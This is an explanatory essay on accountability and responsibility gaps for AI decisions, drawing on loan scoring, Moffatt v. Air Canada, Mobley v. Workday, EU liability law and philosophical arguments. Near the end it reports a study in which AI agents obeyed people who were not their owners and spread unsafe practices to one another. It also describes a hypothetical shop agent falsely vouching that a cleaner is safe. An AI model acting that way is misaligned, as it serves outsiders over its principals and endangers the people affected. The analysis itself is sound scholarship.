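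The participants may have been right to change their minds, because several had tried and failed to find a better allocation. Lee and colleagues warn, however, that such exploration could create an illusion of fairness. The study has other limits. All the groups went through the stages in the same order, and the chance to make changes came with a discussion, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. The stakes were only a few snacks, and no bank or employer had the final say.

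Whether people get what they want also affects how fair they judge a decision to be. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ran an experiment with 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They told the workers that an algorithm would decide who received a qualification that gives access to better-paid work. Some workers saw a table in which the algorithm was wrong about 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, with similar gaps by age and race. Others saw nearly equal error rates. Each worker then received a pass or a fail that was in fact assigned at random.

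Failing lowered the workers' fairness ratings by about 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while seeing the unequal error rates lowered them by only 0.40. Telling workers that the organisation published details of the algorithm, or that staff reviewed its decisions, had no significant effect overall. Telling them about the published details did make their reaction to bias worse, by about half a point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may have been too weak to matter and that another setting could give different results. The workers read only a sentence about transparency and saw none of the published details.

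Perceived fairness matters for its own sake, partly because people care about how others treat them. MacCoun (2005) describes three decades of research in which people cared deeply about process even when the outcome went against them. But perceived fairness is a poor substitute for fair outcomes. If a lender asked applicants how fair it was, those it approved would probably rate it higher than those it rejected, whatever its error rates. It might also improve its ratings among rejected applicants by giving them a hearing that didn't change the decision.

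### From the three concerns to fairer outcomes

Set out in full, the practical case for accountability, transparency and human control has four premises:

1. Transparency allows someone to detect that outcomes are unfair.
2. Human control allows someone to correct them.
3. Accountability gives that person a reason to do so.
4. The correction goes in the right direction.

If all four premises are true, and the person who detects the problem can reach the person who can correct it, outcomes should become fairer. A failure at any point can prevent this. If each premise held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41%. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, since a manager who expects hard questions may look more carefully for problems. Outcomes can also improve in other ways, such as through better records about group B.

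Whether someone detects unfairness depends on who receives the information and what it covers. A rejected applicant from group B has only her letter, and even a perfect explanation of her refusal would not tell her that the lender refuses a quarter of creditworthy people in her group. An auditor with reliable estimates of the four rates could see the gap. The premise would be false if people with relevant information noticed real unfairness no more often than people without it. To test this, a researcher could build a model with a known gap, give error rates or explanations to half the reviewers, and compare how many in each half found the gap.

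The premise about human control would fail if people who knew about an unfair pattern, and wanted to change it, left the decisions much as they were. They might, like the loan officer, have little power to change them, but even formal power may not be enough. In one of the groups that Lee and colleagues studied, two participants agreed that one should give the other an item. A third pointed out how much this would lower the giver's score, and the group left the allocation unchanged, although nothing prevented the transfer.

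The lender may also have little reason to act, because correcting its treatment of group B could cost money and the people it wrongly refuses are not its customers. Accountability, to a regulator for example, is supposed to give it a reason. A test of this premise would compare people who must justify their results with people who have the same information and powers but answer to nobody. If both correct unfair outcomes equally often, the premise is false. It would also fail if those who had to justify their results put their effort into defending the figures. The conflict between measures makes the figures easier to defend, because a lender with unequal true positive rates can point to another measure on which it does better.

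Corrections can also make outcomes less fair, even when every correction is right. Suppose loan officers review the lender's refusals and approve another 50 people, all of whom would repay, but 40 of them come from group A and 10 from group B. The true positive rate rises from 90% to about 97% in group A and from 75% to 77.5% in group B. More people get loans they can repay, but the gap grows from 15 points to about 19. The premise about direction would be false if people's corrections generally left outcomes no fairer than before. Whoever tests it should choose the fairness measure before seeing the results, because the same corrections can narrow the gap on one measure and widen it on another.

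## What accountability is

In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relation between two parties. One has to explain and justify its conduct to the other, the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The first party may face consequences. For a lender, the forum can be a court, a regulator, an auditor or the loan applicant. Accountability can give the lender a reason to correct its mistakes only if somebody can ask about them.

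In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) apply this relation to AI. They call the party that has to answer the "agent", which here means a person or organisation, not an AI agent. They argue that the relation depends on three conditions. The agent must recognise the forum's authority, because otherwise its explanations are voluntary and it can stop giving them. The forum must be separate from the agent and able to question it, since someone who answers only to herself is not accountable. And the forum's scrutiny must limit the agent's power enough that the agent can't use it however it likes.

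The bank in the loan case replied to the applicant's complaint, but said only that it did not know how the software weighed her data. If nothing obliges the bank to find out or to reconsider, she has not held anyone to account.

The condition about authority fits public officials better than banks. Novelli and colleagues trace authority to delegation. Citizens give an official the power to act for them, so the official owes them an account. The applicant never gave the bank power to act for her. Its managers act for the shareholders, who may be happy with a 10% cut-off. Her claim to an account must rest on something else, such as the law or the decision's effect on her life. A bank can therefore be fully accountable to its owners for its lending software while being barely accountable to the people it refuses.

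### Seven questions about a refusal

Novelli and colleagues divide the accountability relation into seven features and pose a question about each. The invented loan case involves two such relations, because the bank is accountable to the applicant and the supplier is accountable to the bank.

| Feature | Bank and applicant | Supplier and bank |
|---|---|---|
| Context (what for?) | Consumer lending | Sale of scoring software |
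| Range (about what?) | The refusal, including the score and the cut-off | The model and its estimates |
| Agent (who?) | The bank | The supplier |
| Forum (to whom?) | The applicant, then a regulator or court | The bank |
| Standard (according to what?) | Credit, data protection and discrimination law | The contract |
| Process (how?) | Request for reasons, complaint, review by a person | Tests and contract reviews |
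| Implications (what follows?) | A new decision, compensation or a fine | Repairs, a refund or a lost contract |

The applicant's first problem is the range of the bank's accountability, which covered the cut-off but not the 12% estimate. The supplier answers for the estimate, but only to the bank. The standards differ too. A contract might promise that the software will keep defaults low, and software could do that while wrongly refusing a quarter of the creditworthy people in one group, which would give the bank little to complain about.

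Novelli and colleagues distinguish four goals that a law on accountability can serve. Compliance means binding the agent to legal, ethical or technical standards. Reporting means having the agent record and explain its conduct, and oversight means having someone examine and evaluate the evidence. Enforcement means imposing consequences on the agent. Lawmakers often emphasise some of these goals and neglect the others. A law that aimed only at reporting would give a refused applicant a better explanation but would not change the decision.

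Accountability can be proactive, setting requirements before anything goes wrong, or reactive, dealing with a harm afterwards. Novelli and colleagues judged that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, combined the two but leaned towards the proactive kind. Checking the supplier's model before its release might spare thousands of people a bad estimate. But that check could not reveal that this applicant missed her payments because she was in hospital, so she would still need a way to complain.

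### Four things it is easy to confuse with accountability

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. Suppose an engineer at the supplier leaves out a batch of old loans because cleaning the records is tedious, although she knows this will make the estimates for young borrowers worse. She is to blame, but if nobody can question her about it, she isn't accountable. The reverse can happen too. A director may have to answer to a regulator for the omission even though he could not have known about it. (Philosophers disagree about whether some harms from AI leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame at all.)

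Legal liability is a duty to pay or to bear some other legal consequence. If a law made the bank pay €500 for every mistaken refusal, whatever the cause, and an insurer settled each claim automatically, the bank would be liable without ever justifying its decisions. Some writers would still call it accountable. Novelli and colleagues quote one who describes a "purely coercive" kind of accountability, which means only that somebody can punish you. Such payments might even improve fairness more than a good explanation would, if they made mistakes expensive enough that the bank tried to make fewer.

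Explainability means that someone can say why a system produced an output. The bank could publish a formula short enough for the applicant to work out her own score and see which factor led to her refusal, without anyone having to defend using that factor or refusing people with a 12% risk. Virginia Dignum's definition makes explainability easy to confuse with accountability because it applies accountability to the system itself, and software can list the factors but can't answer to a court for using them.

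The supplier might store every version of its model and all 200,000 loan records in perfect order so that its system is easy to audit. It is still not accountable if no outsider has a right to see them, or if those who see them cannot act on what they find.

### Many hands

The loan would have gone through if the bank had set its cut-off at 14%, if the supplier had chosen data that produced an estimate of 9%, or if the loan officer had had time to ask about the missed payments and seek an override. The bank, the supplier and the loan officer all contributed to the refusal, but none of them caused it alone. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. Novelli and colleagues argue that AI systems have a similar effect because their results are often hard to trace to a cause. When responsibility is spread this widely, nobody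 may feel obliged to prevent the harm.

They also describe an opposite problem, "many eyes", in which several forums judge the same agent by different standards. For example, a data protection authority might want the bank to collect less personal data, while an equality body wants it to record applicants' ethnicity so that it can compare error rates. The bank could spend a lot of time responding to both without satisfying either.

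The problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to one outcome, seems to be a bigger obstacle to blame than to accountability. Blaming people fairly requires working out what each of them did and knew. But a law can make the bank answer to the applicant for the whole refusal, including any part that was its supplier's fault, and the bank can then take the matter up with the supplier. This arrangement works only if the bank can get the facts from the supplier, or if the law penalizes the bank for not having them.

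In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, including the problem of "many hands". One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Several people and organisations had contributed to the accidents, so it was difficult to hold anyone accountable for them.

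Another of Nissenbaum's barriers was bugs. Programmers regard some bugs as inevitable, which can make the harm from them look like bad luck. Prediction errors in lending can have the same effect. The supplier can truthfully tell the applicant that no model is perfect, but that does not justify the number of errors or explain why one group bears more of them. In 2022, Nissenbaum, A. Feder Cooper and other colleagues returned to the four barriers and made a similar point about machine learning.

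People also blame the computer, as the bank's complaints desk did. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies claim property rights in their programs but use licences to disclaim responsibility for what the programs do. The supplier in the loan case did both when it called its formula a trade secret and said the bank was responsible.

### An airline and its chatbot

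Air Canada came close to blaming the computer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case it lost before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, a rule given on another page of its website.

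Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

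The Air Canada case has all the elements of Bovens's relation: an airline that had to justify itself, a tribunal that could question and judge it, a standard of reasonable care and an order to pay. The tribunal didn't need an explanation of the software, because it could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's actual policy. Air Canada gave it no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt got the money only after going to a forum that could order payment.

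Air Canada denied Moffatt's account of the reduced fare but did not say what the fare would have been, although it was best placed to know. The tribunal inferred that evidence of the fare would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight.

Moffatt's case was easy in some ways. One company ran the website and sold the tickets, and he had a screenshot of a plainly wrong statement. The loan applicant has no record of how the model produced her 12% and no official answer to compare it with. The decision in Moffatt's case also doesn't bind other courts.

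### A supplier and other companies' rejections

*Mobley v. Workday* is a harder case because the supplier and the deployers are separate companies. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

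In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that American discrimination law did not cover it as a software vendor. The law covers an employer's "agents", meaning outsiders to whom the employer has handed one of its traditional functions, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants. It made no difference that software did the rejecting. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent even if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

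The judge had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, to employers who do not know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge observed that apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. This is a severe case of the problem of many hands, because one company has the knowledge and another has the legal duty.

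Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She allowed his claims that the software had a discriminatory effect to proceed. Her ruling established that Workday might be liable for rejections, but did not decide whether its tools were biased.

In May 2025 the age claim became a nationwide collective action, which other applicants could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the bar for this step as low. The group could be very large. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Workday told the court 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)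 reports that Lin allowed further claims in June 2026, including one that the software could screen out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history.

Workday calls the claims false and says it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson told ITPro in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. On 10 November 2026, the company asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features, which employers switch on and configure themselves, scored or screened the vast majority of them. Workday says that 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one of these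 features and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over contains no ages.

If Workday is right about those employers, many of the applicants are blaming software that never assessed them. They could hardly have known this, since applicants see only the rejection. Whoever is right, nobody can calculate whether older applicants fared worse until the missing ages are available. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. More than three years after suing, Mobley has a forum that can question Workday, but the forum has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

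### Who carries the liability, and who has the evidence

Developers can also use contracts to avoid answering for their systems. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, reported that the big companies that develop AI have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy it. It found that deployers are often less powerful and not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so, and calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It also recommends due diligence duties for developers, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform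 inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline passed without any commitments.

The committee took evidence from more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. Such evidence can establish that a problem exists, but not how many contracts have it. The committee's principle would also divide the duties in the loan case between the developer and the bank. The developer is best placed to test the model for unequal errors, and only the bank can change the cut-off or give its loan officer fewer than forty files a day.

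Even if the law is clear about who must explain a decision, that organisation may not have the evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov (November 2026), points out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. Suppose the supplier updates its model a month after the bank refuses the applicant. The bank has her application and the figure of 12%, but if neither company kept the old version, nobody can run her application through it again, and any explanation the bank gives her will be partly a guess. The bank could have prevented this with a contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions and hand over the records when someone complains.

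The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with both problems for some kinds of harm. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software and AI systems and treats the developer as a manufacturer. A developer cannot use a contract to escape this liability to the injured person. Nissenbaum had recommended strict liability for defective consumer software thirty years earlier.

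An injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. A presumption of defect goes further than the Canadian tribunal's inference about the missing fare, because it can replace proof that the software itself was faulty.

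The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A user could therefore bring a claim against the developer of an AI agent if a defect caused it to permanently delete the user's family photographs. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves count as damage, so the directive would not cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets, a rejected job application or a refused loan. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The loan applicant would still have to rely on credit, data protection or discrimination law.

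## Can anyone be responsible for what an AI system does?

A law can make a company pay for the damage its software causes without settling whether anyone there deserves blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody deserves blame for some of the harm done by machines that learn. Nobody is to blame for harm done by lightning either, but few people think someone ought to be responsible for it. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible, although no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

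### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with how people assign responsibility for harm caused by ordinary products. If someone uses a candle in the usual way and burns down her house, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows how a candle normally behaves, so the user can control that, but she can't control an explosion.

Machines that keep learning after they are sold don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, the lift system in an office tower keeps adjusting itself to traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted this delay. The engineers also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the system learns by trial and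 error.

The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. For some of what learning systems do, neither the makers nor the users had that control.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

Most of the essay defends the premise about makers and users. Matthias takes it for granted that the machine can't be responsible. He also rejects two simple solutions. He thinks society will not stop using such systems, because it will not give up what they do. He also argues that requiring an expert to check every output would make some systems pointless, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist.

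The bank's scoring model is more predictable than the lift because its 500 trees stay the same until the supplier replaces them. The supplier can test the model before the bank uses it on anyone. But the supplier can't predict which applicants it will score wrongly, so the same problem arises with a single refusal.

### Replies to the argument

Whether makers and users are responsible for what an AI system does depends largely on what they have to foresee. People blame a driver who speeds past a school even though she can't know whether she will hit a child, or which one. A supplier likewise can't know which people its model will wrongly refuse, but it knows there will be some and may know roughly how many. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies this reasoning to managers, who can be culpable for putting a car on the road when they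 know that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also thinks that knowing 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't help, since it doesn't guarantee that the next one will. This reply seems too quick. Selling the lift is a different act from causing the delay, but somebody controlled the sale, and a careful seller would want to know the failure rate.

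But the objection does not apply to a careful supplier. If the supplier tested the model well, warned the bank about its errors and had good reason to think the benefits outweighed them, an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses may have nobody to blame. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that this is a responsibility gap. They argue that either nobody is to blame for the harm, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They focus instead on whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

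Someone still has to set that level. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this objection to a similar proposal, which compares AI to bridges that sometimes collapse through nobody's fault. Bridge builders have standards of reasonable care, but people are still arguing about whether and how to write such standards for AI. Engineers should not settle the matter alone, because they may honestly consider their precautions sufficient when the public would not.

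The premise that responsibility requires control looks weaker in law than in morality. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its staff commit at work. Neither rule requires the payer to have foreseen the harm. But an employer who pays for a driver's crash has not necessarily done anything wrong, so the premise can still hold for blame.

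Some philosophers look for a kind of responsibility between owing compensation and deserving blame. Trystan Goetze proposed in 2022 that developers are morally entangled with the systems they make and so have a vicarious responsibility for what those systems do. Their position is roughly like that of a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window. The parent will apologise and offer to replace it even if she was not careless, and the neighbour would think less of her if she didn't. Nyholm and Lang similarly propose that people involved with medical AI whose workings are hidden should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. Kiener (2022) asks whether people can become responsible in such cases just by choosing to. Even if they can, neither of the two companies the loan applicant dealt with chose to take responsibility, though both had ample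 opportunity.

The remaining premise is that the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Daniel Tigard, who denied in 2021 that there is any responsibility gap, argued that our practices of holding responsible are flexible enough to include new technological entities. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea using the example of maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software. Even Matthias, in *From coder to creator* (2009), proposed five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines.

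Holding an AI agent itself liable could help when nobody can find its owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the owner is known, holding the agent liable could make things worse, because a company could give its agent $100 and tell every claimant to seek compensation from the agent. Air Canada tried something similar when it denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer.

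### Are gaps always bad?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic than Matthias and thinks that responsibility gaps need not be a problem, even if autonomous systems create them. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, calls this view incoherent, because a gap in responsibility means that something is missing that ought to be there. Champagne may be right about the word "gap", but Königs could give it up and still ask what is lost when no one is to blame for a harm.

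Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to prevent harm, and that victims are less likely to get compensation. They also cite the philosopher John Danaher's earlier worry that people who want somebody to punish may settle for a scapegoat.

Danaher himself argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are worth having. His case rests on tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them whatever she does, and the choice may trouble her for years. People often cope by handing such choices to somebody else, who then bears the burden. Letting a machine choose could reduce that burden, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

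This argument is fairly persuasive for the ventilator, at least if doctors and the public have openly agreed on the rule that the machine applies. It doesn't apply to the loan. The bank refused the applicant because it expected to lose money on people with her score, and asking its managers to defend that decision would not be tragic.

### Four gaps instead of one

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps.

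A gap in *culpability*, the kind that worried Matthias, arises when nobody can legitimately be blamed. A gap in *moral accountability* arises when people can't explain their own decisions, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software. A gap in *public accountability* is a similar failure in government, where discretion moves from front-line officials to programmers and private contractors, whose work citizens can't easily examine. A gap in *active responsibility* arises when people who design or use AI don't realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. For example, a manager may sincerely believe that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern.

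Applying these distinctions to the replies above gives roughly the following picture.

| Reply | Culpability | Moral accountability | Public accountability | Active responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame those who deploy carelessly | Closes it where someone was careless | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Helps, by giving people a reason to take care |
| Strict or vicarious liability | Leaves it open, but pays the victim | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Helps if the payments hurt |
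| Entangled or voluntary responsibility | Puts amends in place of blame | Helps if the person can get the facts | Helps only if officials take it on | Closes it for those who act on it |
| Sanctions on the AI agent | Leaves it open, but may pay the victim | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | May widen it |
| Acceptance of some gaps | Leaves it open on purpose | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

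The column for public accountability has the fewest entries. When an agency refuses someone a benefit, that person needs an official who can get the facts from a contractor, and arguments about blame don't provide one. Explainable software would help, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it neither sufficient nor always necessary. For example, a commander who deploys a weapon he knows is unpredictable can be culpable for the deaths it causes, even if nobody can explain what it did.

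### Blaming the nearest person

People can also blame the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

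Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator in the driving seat but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, since investigators found that her phone had distracted her. But her job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself, which is hard to do attentively for hours, and she had no say in how the car recognised pedestrians.

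The bank's loan officer is in a similar position. If a newspaper reported that the bank had refused a creditworthy woman, the bank could truthfully reply that a trained employee had reviewed her file and was allowed to override the software, though in practice he had little freedom to do so. A rule that requires a human reviewer can therefore provide someone to blame without making the mistake any less likely.

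### A purchase that nobody approved

AI agents make responsibility harder to assign because they act without asking and deal with one another. Suppose the owner of a small nursery tells her agent to keep the cleaning cupboard stocked and lets it spend up to $80 at a time. It finds a cheap floor cleaner and asks the shop's agent whether the product is safe around small children. The shop's agent wrongly says yes, and a price-comparison agent run by another company gives the same answer. The nursery's agent orders the cleaner, somebody at the nursery opens the bottle without reading the label, and a child gets a chemical burn.

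Matthias's argument suggests there may be a responsibility gap here, because the owner didn't know about the order, none of the developers could have predicted this exchange, and the agents can't be responsible. But the developers may well have known that exchanges of this kind go wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and other tools, and saw agents obey people who were not their owners and spread unsafe practices to one another. A developer that knows this and still lets its agent buy chemicals on another agent's word has taken a risk it could have avoided by requiring approval for hazardous goods.

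How much blame the owner deserves depends partly on what the developer told her. If the developer warned her that the agent tends to accept shops' claims as true, she should have kept chemicals off the list. If the developer told her she could stop worrying about supplies, she is closer to a crumple zone, taking blame that belongs partly to the developer because she is the person the parents deal with.

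Strict liability would help the child most. Under the EU's new product rules, the family could sue over a defective cleaner or a defective agent without showing that anyone was careless. Such a lawsuit would not settle which of the companies had behaved badly. Goetze's account would have each developer answer for its own agent's part, which would at least give the parents several people to question. Danaher's defence of responsibility gaps does not apply here, because nobody faced a tragic choice.

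Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, offer a way to work out which messages mattered. Their system keeps a signed, tamper-evident record of every message between agents, then reruns the episode with particular messages removed. A message gets a responsibility of 1 if removing it alone would have prevented the harm, and 1/2 if one other message would have had to be removed as well. The nursery's agent gets 1, because without its order there would have been no cleaner. If either assurance of safety would have been enough to trigger the order, the shop's agent and the comparison agent get 1/2 each. The figures can add up to more than 1, as they do here, because they measure how much each participant mattered rather than its share of a fixed total.

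Du and Chen also distinguish causing harm from doing wrong. Their system finds a participant culpable only if it broke a registered duty and the breach made a difference. An order under $80 broke no rule, so the nursery's agent would be central to causing the harm but not culpable. This distinction is useful, but it makes the verdict depend on whoever wrote the duties. If they didn't include a duty to check chemicals, the system wouldn't find anyone culpable for failing to check them. The system also can't detect influence outside the recorded channel. Du and Chen intend its findings to inform human and legal judgment, not to replace it.

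### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Whether responsibility has a fixed total is crucial to a mathematical relative of Matthias's argument. In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set four axioms for sharing out responsibility among people and AI agents:

- **Attributability:** a participant can have a share only if its action affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** its share can't exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome when it acted.
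- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant must have a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

A single-locus scheme gives each share of responsibility to an individual participant and none to a group. According to one theorem, no such scheme satisfies all four axioms under certain conditions.

One condition is a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. The nursery owner and her agent would form such a loop if she reacted to its purchases and it adapted to her reactions. The other condition is that the agents have enough autonomy. In the theorem, autonomy is how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, with each rated from 0 to 1. An agent with 0.9 on one and 0.8 on the other has an autonomy of 0.72.

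Let *n* be the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and *A* the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in these loops. Some outcomes depend only on what happens inside the loop, so attributability rules out a share for anyone else. Everyone inside has to predict at least one agent whose reasoning is partly hidden, and the paper derives from this that nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − *A*. By the foreseeability bound, the shares together can't exceed *n* × (1 − *A*). Completeness requires them to reach 1, which is impossible if

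*A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 in a loop of two, two-thirds in a loop of three, and 0.9 in a loop of ten. If the autonomy is 0.7 in a loop of three, each participant can have at most 30% of the responsibility, and together they can have at most 90%, so at least a tenth cannot be assigned to anyone. This contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity, so giving that up would not help. More audits would not help either unless they made the agents less autonomous or easier to predict.

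Two of the paper's invented examples fall below the threshold for a loop of three. A hospital's diagnostic agents have an autonomy of 0.175, while a group of trading agents comes close to the threshold at 0.621. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups of people and agents, and the results matched the theorem. They acknowledge that this confirms that the model is consistent, but not that it fits real systems.

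The foreseeability bound is the axiom most open to doubt, because it turns a 30% chance of harm into a 30% cap on responsibility. Someone who knowingly exposes a child to a 30% chance of a burn, for no good reason, doesn't escape 70% of the blame. Dropping the bound removes the contradiction, because a scheme can then assign all the responsibility to any one participant whose action made a difference, much as strict liability does. The step that limits everyone's foresight is also questionable, because an outcome that happens nearly every time is easy to foresee even if people know little about the agents' reasoning.

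Another option is to share liability. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of a harm that can't be divided, and the child's family can collect from whichever company has the money. Nobody has to divide responsibility into individual shares that add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for the shared arrangements they think necessary above the threshold, and they suggest holding coalitions accountable. A regulator could also leave some responsibility unassigned. If a scheme had to allocate only 90%, the threshold in a loop of three would rise to 0.7.

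In any case, the model doesn't fit the nursery well. It assigns no responsibility to a developer who built the agent but takes no part in the loop, although the developer's choices shaped everything the agent did. And if the owner sets her $80 rule once and never looks at the purchases again, the loop has no person in it, so the theorem doesn't apply. It would be strange if her paying less attention made responsibility easier to assign.

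If Matthias is right that machines can't be responsible, however, the problem is worse than the theorem implies, because the theorem allows AI agents to have shares of responsibility. If only people can have shares, one person in a loop with two agents can have at most 1 − *A* of the responsibility. At an autonomy (*A*) of 0.5, well below the threshold, at least half of the responsibility is already missing.

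### What a machine cannot do

In the theorem, making the agents less autonomous restores a workable scheme. But Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argued in August, in *No One to Blame*, that some unaccountability arises because AI systems lack capacities that accountability requires, and that better engineering will not change this. Accountability needs someone who can face consequences, and an AI system can't feel remorse or experience punishment. Institutions can in principle overcome barriers such as responsibility being spread across many people, but they can't make up for the missing capacities.

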